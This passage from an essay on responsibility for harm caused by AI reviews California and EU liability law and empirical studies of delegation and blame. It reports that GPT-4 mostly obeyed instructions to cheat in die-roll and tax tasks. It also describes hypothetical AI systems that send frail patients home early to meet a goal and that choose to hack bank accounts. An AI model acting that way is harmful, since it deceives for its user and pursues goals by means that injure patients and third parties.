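Ryan worried that the maker of a self-driving car might deny responsibility for a crash by saying that the car was autonomous. California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, rules out this defence in civil cases. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

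The rule does not make anyone liable. The person suing still has to prove her case, which often means proving negligence. Defendants can still offer evidence that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault.

The language model in the earlier example decides discharges and keeps notes, one of which leads it to assume that families usually cope. If it sends home a patient who then dies, a Californian hospital cannot defend itself by saying that the model made the decision. But it can say that its staff read the notes every week and had no reason to think this one was dangerous. Legislators have thus rejected the idea that a machine's independence is by itself an excuse, and have left the courts to address Matthias's more serious point, that people may be unable to foresee what such a machine will do.

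The rule also does not determine how developers and users should divide liability. A hospital and its supplier could each present evidence that the other was at fault, as they could with any other product.

### Software as a product in European law

When a product kills or injures someone, the European Union does not require claimants to prove that the manufacturer was careless. They must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. The revised Product Liability Directive, which replaces rules from 1985, makes clear that software, including an AI system, is a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after that date, and the older rules continue to govern earlier products.

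Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This standard resembles the normative expectations in Nickel's account, but it protects anyone the product injures, including people who never trusted it or knew it existed. The patient therefore has a claim of her own, which Nickel's argument could not give her because it rests on the clinician's trust.

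The directive also deals with some of the difficulties that people have in proving what went wrong inside complicated software:

- In deciding whether a product is defective, courts take account of its ability to keep learning after release.
- A manufacturer can be liable for defects that arise later from updates under its control, or from its failure to supply updates needed for safety.
- If a claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
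- A court can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

Suppose the company sells a new discharge score in Europe in 2027 and a patient over 85 dies at home after a green rating. Her daughter would have to show that the score was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that this led to her mother's death, but she would not have to find out which manager left the warning out of the manual. Showing this may be difficult if the score makes fewer mistakes than doctors do. One of the 130 unavoidable mistakes would not show that the score was defective, so the company might owe the family nothing under the directive, although Kiener would say that it owes them an answer.

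A manufacturer can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Lauwaert and Oimann admit that there may be a responsibility gap for this kind of failure. The directive lets member states remove this defence. The manufacturer may therefore pay for such a failure in some countries and the victim may bear the loss in others, but neither arrangement implies that the manufacturer was to blame.

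The directive is mainly about manufacturers. A hospital that only uses a score is not liable under it, though one that substantially modifies the score may count as a manufacturer. The directive also doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial losses, so neither Mobley nor Moffatt could have used it.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who sue over someone's fault, including the fault of AI users. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement, and it did so later that year. A claim that a hospital used a score carelessly therefore still depends mostly on national law.

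### What compensation leaves out

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that even if victims can get compensation without proving fault, deciding who pays does not settle who was responsible or how to prevent the next failure. They do not oppose changing liability rules, but they call the belief that legal reform can solve the problem by itself "legal solutionism".

Liability deals only with harm that somebody can prove. A company that sells an untested score and happens to injure nobody has still done wrong, but it has no one to compensate. Many small faults can also add up to a large harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci borrow the example of pollution, where suing each person for her share would make little sense, though others may still blame her for it.

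A rich company may also treat compensation as a cost of doing business. Suppose testing the score on patients over 85 would cost 3 million dollars, and the company expects to pay 2 million to the families of those who die because it did not test. If it cares only about money, it will skip the test and pay every family in full. Its managers will then have let patients die to save a million dollars. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think blame and political pressure sometimes influence such a company more than liability does. They also want engineers and managers to feel responsible for preventing harm before any court is involved.

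Someone who favours compensation without fault can reply that victims mostly need repair and prevention. A family that has lost a parent's income needs money soon, but disputes about fault are slow. Mobley's case has lasted nearly four years without a trial. Liability can also encourage prevention if the payments are large enough. If the company in the example expected to pay 4 million dollars, it would run the test. People who fear blame also have a reason to say little, which makes it harder for others to learn from their mistakes.

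This is a good argument for separating compensation from blame, but a weaker one for doing without explanations, because prevention depends on them. A hospital that doesn't know why a score failed can't tell whether to correct the score, change how staff use it or replace it. Other hospitals using the same score also can't learn from a payment that they have a problem.

Since 1974, New Zealand has compensated people for accidental injuries regardless of fault, and in return they generally cannot sue for damages. Patients who want to know why their treatment went wrong can still complain to a separate official, the Health and Disability Commissioner, who can investigate and recommend that a hospital apologise or change its practice.

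Where no agency investigates a failure, a family that settles early can end up with money but no explanation, because court-ordered disclosure does not help people who have already settled. In Tempe, the public learned about the disabled brakes and the missing second crew member because a federal agency investigates serious transport accidents. A death at home after a green label would be unlikely to prompt such an investigation, so the daughter would have to rely on the hospital and the company to tell her what they knew.

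## What studies show about delegating, building and blaming

Court cases and inquiries each examine a single failure after it has happened. Researchers have also studied how people behave when they delegate to AI, where practitioners think their own responsibility ends, and whom the public blames when an AI system does harm. Many arguments about accountability rely on claims about what people do, know or want, and researchers can test some of these claims, though their studies cannot show who deserves blame.

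### Cheating through a machine

Psychologists often measure dishonesty with a task in which participants see a die roll, report the number and earn more for higher numbers, so they can make money by lying. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues used it to test whether people cheat more when a machine does the reporting, and published the results in *Nature* in 2025. They ran 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. Some participants reported their own rolls, and others instructed a machine in one of three ways.

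| Who reported | What the participant chose | Participants who stayed honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | The number to report | 95% |
| A machine that followed rules | What to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine that learned from examples | Data from a player who was honest, cheated sometimes or always reported six | About half |
| A machine that pursued a goal | A point on a seven-point scale from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | 12–16% |

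The researchers think that a machine puts moral distance between people and their actions, and that a vague goal lets them cheat without having to say so. The scale may also explain part of the difference. Someone who reports her own roll either tells the truth or lies, but someone who picks the middle of a scale may think she has found a reasonable compromise.

In the die-roll task, a vague instruction is a poor excuse for the person who gives it. The only way to earn more than the die allows is to misreport the roll, so a participant who selects "maximize profit" knows roughly what she is asking for, even though she never told the machine to lie. She has about as much control over the lie as someone who writes a rule to report six every time.

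Outside the laboratory, there are usually honest ways to pursue a goal. Suppose a hospital manager tells a language model to shorten the average stay by half a day. The model could do this by getting scans done sooner, but it sends frail patients home early instead. The manager did not intend this, so he is less blameworthy than if he had ordered it. But he let the model choose the means, so he should have ruled out any he could not defend and checked which it used. If he kept the instruction vague so that he would not have to know, he was laundering his agency, and the vagueness counts against him.

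The results also matter for interface designers. If most users cheat when they set a goal, and only a quarter do when they write rules, a company that sells goal-setting software for tax returns can expect more false returns than if its users wrote rules. The company shares the blame for them if it could have offered a safer design. Its customers are still accountable because they could have resisted the temptation to cheat, even if most people don't.

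The researchers also asked participants to write instructions in ordinary language, then gave those instructions to human agents and language models. Both groups followed honest instructions more than 96 per cent of the time. When the instructions asked for as much cheating as possible, human agents complied 42 per cent of the time in the die-roll task and 26 per cent in a task about reporting income for tax. GPT-4 complied 93 per cent of the time in the die-roll task and 61 per cent in the tax task. The people who refused gave up a chance of a bonus. An employee who refuses an order gives her manager a reason to reconsider, and a manager who replaces her with a compliant model loses that check.

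The language models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. An instruction from the user that explicitly forbade cheating in that task worked best to prevent it, and general encouragement to behave ethically worked less well. This supports the idea that people who delegate should state specific limits. The experiments do not show how often managers cheat when patients' lives are at stake, because participants stood to gain only small sums and had no victim to think about.

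### Where practitioners think their responsibility ends

In *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, Orr and Davis (2020) interviewed 21 practitioners in Australia, a third each from companies, the public sector and universities. All considered ethics an important part of their work, but they placed much of the responsibility for it elsewhere. They said that the law, their employers and their clients set the aims, and that a finished product's effects depended on its users and on the machine itself. One participant relied on the company's ethical motto but could not remember it. Another compared the work to making guns for an army. The practitioners accepted responsibility for technical choices, partly because nobody else understood those choices.

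Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers and found that the way they build software encourages them to see responsibility as someone else's. Engineers assemble systems from modules, self-contained parts that other people can use without knowing how they work. Someone who made general-purpose tools compared himself to a manufacturer of pipe-making equipment whose customer uses the pipes for gun barrels. An engineer who built translation demonstrations knew that the translations could be biased, but thought the client who deployed them was ultimately responsible. A technical lead who made virtual-reality software for defence companies was glad that programme managers dealt with the customers, because he could "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

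The engineers rarely denied that their software could do harm, but they thought preventing it was somebody else's job. This weakens the excuse that they didn't know, at least about the general kind of harm. The translation engineer could not know whom a biased translation would hurt, but he could have written a warning for the next engineer instead of assuming that she would think of it. Such cases do not meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, and the interviews suggest that they are a normal result of dividing up the work.

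Engineers sometimes acted on what they knew. One client wanted software to track garment workers' movements. An engineer watched the client's videos, saw people working from 6 a.m. to 9 p.m., and realised that the software would report them for taking breaks. Her team kept putting the project off until the client gave up. She could act partly because she had looked at the data herself, which many engineers never have a reason to do.

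AI agents have made it less clear who is responsible for what. Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 IBM developers who had worked on reducing the risks of such agents. Fifteen said they had limited ownership of risks that came from other teams' components or that they considered outside their role. One of them said, "I'm the tech guy", and thought the organisation was responsible if the agent behaved inconsistently despite his efforts. Eight said it can be unclear who is accountable for what an agent does. A developer whose agent combined parts from several teams found it hard to say whose failure it was when something went wrong.

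Some of these developers had a real excuse. One team depended on a tool with a security flaw it could not fix, and the team that owned the tool did not treat the flaw as a priority. The developers looked for workarounds, but they could still decide whether to release their agent and what to tell its users.

Business pressures also led the IBM developers to give priority to risks that threatened the product's performance or its adoption by users, and 22 of them said safety measures added to engineering costs. One had put off dealing with the risk that the agent might exploit its users' trust, because it was "much longer along the road map". On Nickel's account, a company cannot postpone this once it has released the agent, because inviting users' trust obliges the company to deserve it.

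These samples are small and include only people who agreed to talk, and they show what practitioners say more reliably than what they do. The IBM counts include only people who brought up a topic, so others may have agreed without mentioning it. An engineer who has an obligation does not lose it by believing that it belongs to somebody else. The interviews do support Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's claim that there is a gap in active responsibility for preventing harm.

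Not all practitioners pass responsibility on. In *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), an interview study of how people make sense of AI, one developer insisted that developers cannot blame their data. Another first said responsibility was spread too widely to belong to any particular group, but then said that only developers who know where the data comes from can remove its biases. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated how responsible different groups are for addressing 24 risks. For nearly all the risks, the median rating for developers of general-purpose AI was "highly" or "primarily" responsible, the top two of five categories. The people most vulnerable to the risks were mostly rated "minimally" or "moderately" responsible. These ratings are about who should prevent harm, so they do not determine who is to blame after it happens.

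The IBM developers disagreed about whether to blame users. One called the agent "just a tool for the office worker" and thought the worker was to blame if it did not work well. Another said a company should not fire an employee for an agent's mistake. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people who program with AI agents, gives a reason to side with the second developer. Agents can produce code that users do not know enough to evaluate, and users may approve it because it looks plausible and passes automatic checks. They are then formally responsible for code they do not understand, and asking for their approval at the end does not solve this.

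### Whom people blame

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) studied how blame changes with how much discretion an AI system has. In five experiments, participants in Britain and the United States read short stories in which someone hacks into bank accounts. The first experiment had 50 participants, and the others recruited about 160 each. Participants rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so blaming one party more did not force them to blame another less. The table gives the average ratings from the second and third experiments.

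| What happened | Blame for the person | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| A person told the AI to hack accounts, and it did | 87 | 47 |
| A person asked the AI to make money, and it decided to hack accounts | 50 | 74 |
| The AI decided by itself to seek money and to hack accounts | 49 | 73 |
| The AI told a person to hack accounts, and he did | 87 | 57 |
| The AI asked a person to make money, and he decided to hack accounts | 94 | 26 |

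Participants put most of the blame on whoever chose the crime, even when the user chose it and the AI carried it out. When the AI chose the crime, it made almost no further difference whether it also chose the goal. Participants blamed people more than machines in the same role. A person who decided to hack accounts received 94 points of blame, while an AI that did so received 74.

In the fourth experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the company that developed the AI to the stories. In one version, the company's tests had shown that the AI could attack banks, and it released the AI anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, it had not run the tests. Participants saw the company as a major cause of the losses in both versions, so the AI's presence did not protect it. Compared with people who had read the stories without a company, they blamed the user less but judged the AI about as harshly.

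Some of the ratings are hard to defend. In the story where the AI chose both the goal and the crime, the user had done nothing wrong but still received 49 points of blame. In the fifth experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. Blame for a user who had only asked for money fell from 50 points to 28, although he had done the same thing. Followers of Strawson would have to dismiss reactions like these as unfitting. A company could exploit them by describing its product as a collection of components.

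*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), an early version of work that Awad and colleagues published in 2020, found that people also blamed a machine less when it shared control of a car with a human than when the car was fully autonomous. Participants read about crashes under shared control, in some of which one driver made a mistake and the other failed to step in. They rated humans and machines as equally competent, so perceived competence did not explain the reduced blame. They put some blame on passengers in fully autonomous cars, who had no control over the driving.

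The two studies are more consistent than they may seem, because the human drivers had made mistakes of their own, whereas the user who asked an AI for money had not asked for anything illegal. When a human and a machine both do something wrong, people tend to blame mainly the human. In the Tempe crash, both the software and the safety driver failed, so a jury with this tendency might have been too harsh on the driver and too lenient on the company that designed the software.

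Other results vary with the setting. Carro and Lagnado mention studies in which people blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers, and a farming study in which people blamed a robot less than a human or a corporation for the same decision. In health care, Qiao and colleagues found that people judged humans and AI about equally. We therefore cannot use the ratings for a bank robbery to predict how a family would divide the blame for a discharge.

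### Whether people want someone to punish

Danaher predicted that when robots cause harm, people will want to punish someone and find no fitting target. Carro and Lagnado's experiments give this some support, because participants readily blamed an AI that most philosophers think is not a fitting target. But the experiments measured blame, and a person can blame a machine without wanting to punish it. Someone who gives an AI 74 points may mean only that the software was faulty.

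The participants also found human targets, but this counts less against Danaher than it seems to, because the company in the stories had either ignored its tests or failed to run them. That made it a fitting target, and Danaher was mainly concerned with makers who had not been reckless or grossly negligent. To test his prediction, researchers would have to describe a company that tested its AI thoroughly and could not have foreseen the crime, and ask participants whether anyone should be punished. They could then tell some participants that nobody would be punished, and measure whether this left them dissatisfied or led them to choose a scapegoat. The answers would still show only whether people want to punish a careful company, not whether it deserves punishment.

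### Whether talk of trust relieves developers of blame

Ryan worries that calling AI trustworthy helps its makers avoid responsibility. Dorsch and Deroy (2025), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, tested the effect of the word. They gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI", then asked them to judge three situations involving driver-assistance AI. On a five-point scale, the "trustworthy" group rated the AI's blameworthiness 3.50 on average, and the "reliable" group rated it 3.52. The average ratings of its accountability were 3.47 and 3.53. Neither difference was statistically significant.

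In Dorsch and Deroy's study, participants who had read about trustworthy AI were more likely to think that automotive AI cares about our well-being. This may be a direct effect of the guidelines they read, under which trustworthy AI should care about ethical norms. Reading about trustworthy AI did not change how much participants blamed the AI. However, Dorsch and Deroy did not ask about the manufacturer, which is what Ryan worries about.

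In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms changes whom people hold responsible for harms. In their main comparison, 718 Americans read several pages about language models or recommendation systems. Half the versions used human terms, such as how models "think", and half avoided them. Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by responsibility for various harms, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. The data favoured the hypothesis that the wording made no difference to these rankings.

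This is better evidence against Ryan's worry, but it has limits. Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic dangers from AI, which made them much more negative about its effect on society but did not noticeably change how they ranked users and developers. People's views about responsibility may therefore be too stable for an hour of reading to change, whatever the wording, though years of advertising could still change them. Carro and Lagnado also cite a study by Joo in which people who saw more of a mind in an AI blamed it more and held the human involved less accountable. If talk of trust gradually leads people to see AI as having a mind, Ryan could still be right about the long term.

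Ryan's worry also concerns what makers say about themselves, which the interviews address better than the surveys. Some of Orr and Davis's practitioners assigned part of the responsibility to machines that develop in unpredictable ways. But the participant who compared AI to guns, and the IBM developer who blamed the office worker, passed on responsibility by calling the product a tool. Ryan would prefer people to see AI in roughly that way, as something they rely on but don't trust. Yet a company that calls its discharge score a tool instead of calling it trustworthy can still tell the daughter that the clinician should have used it better.
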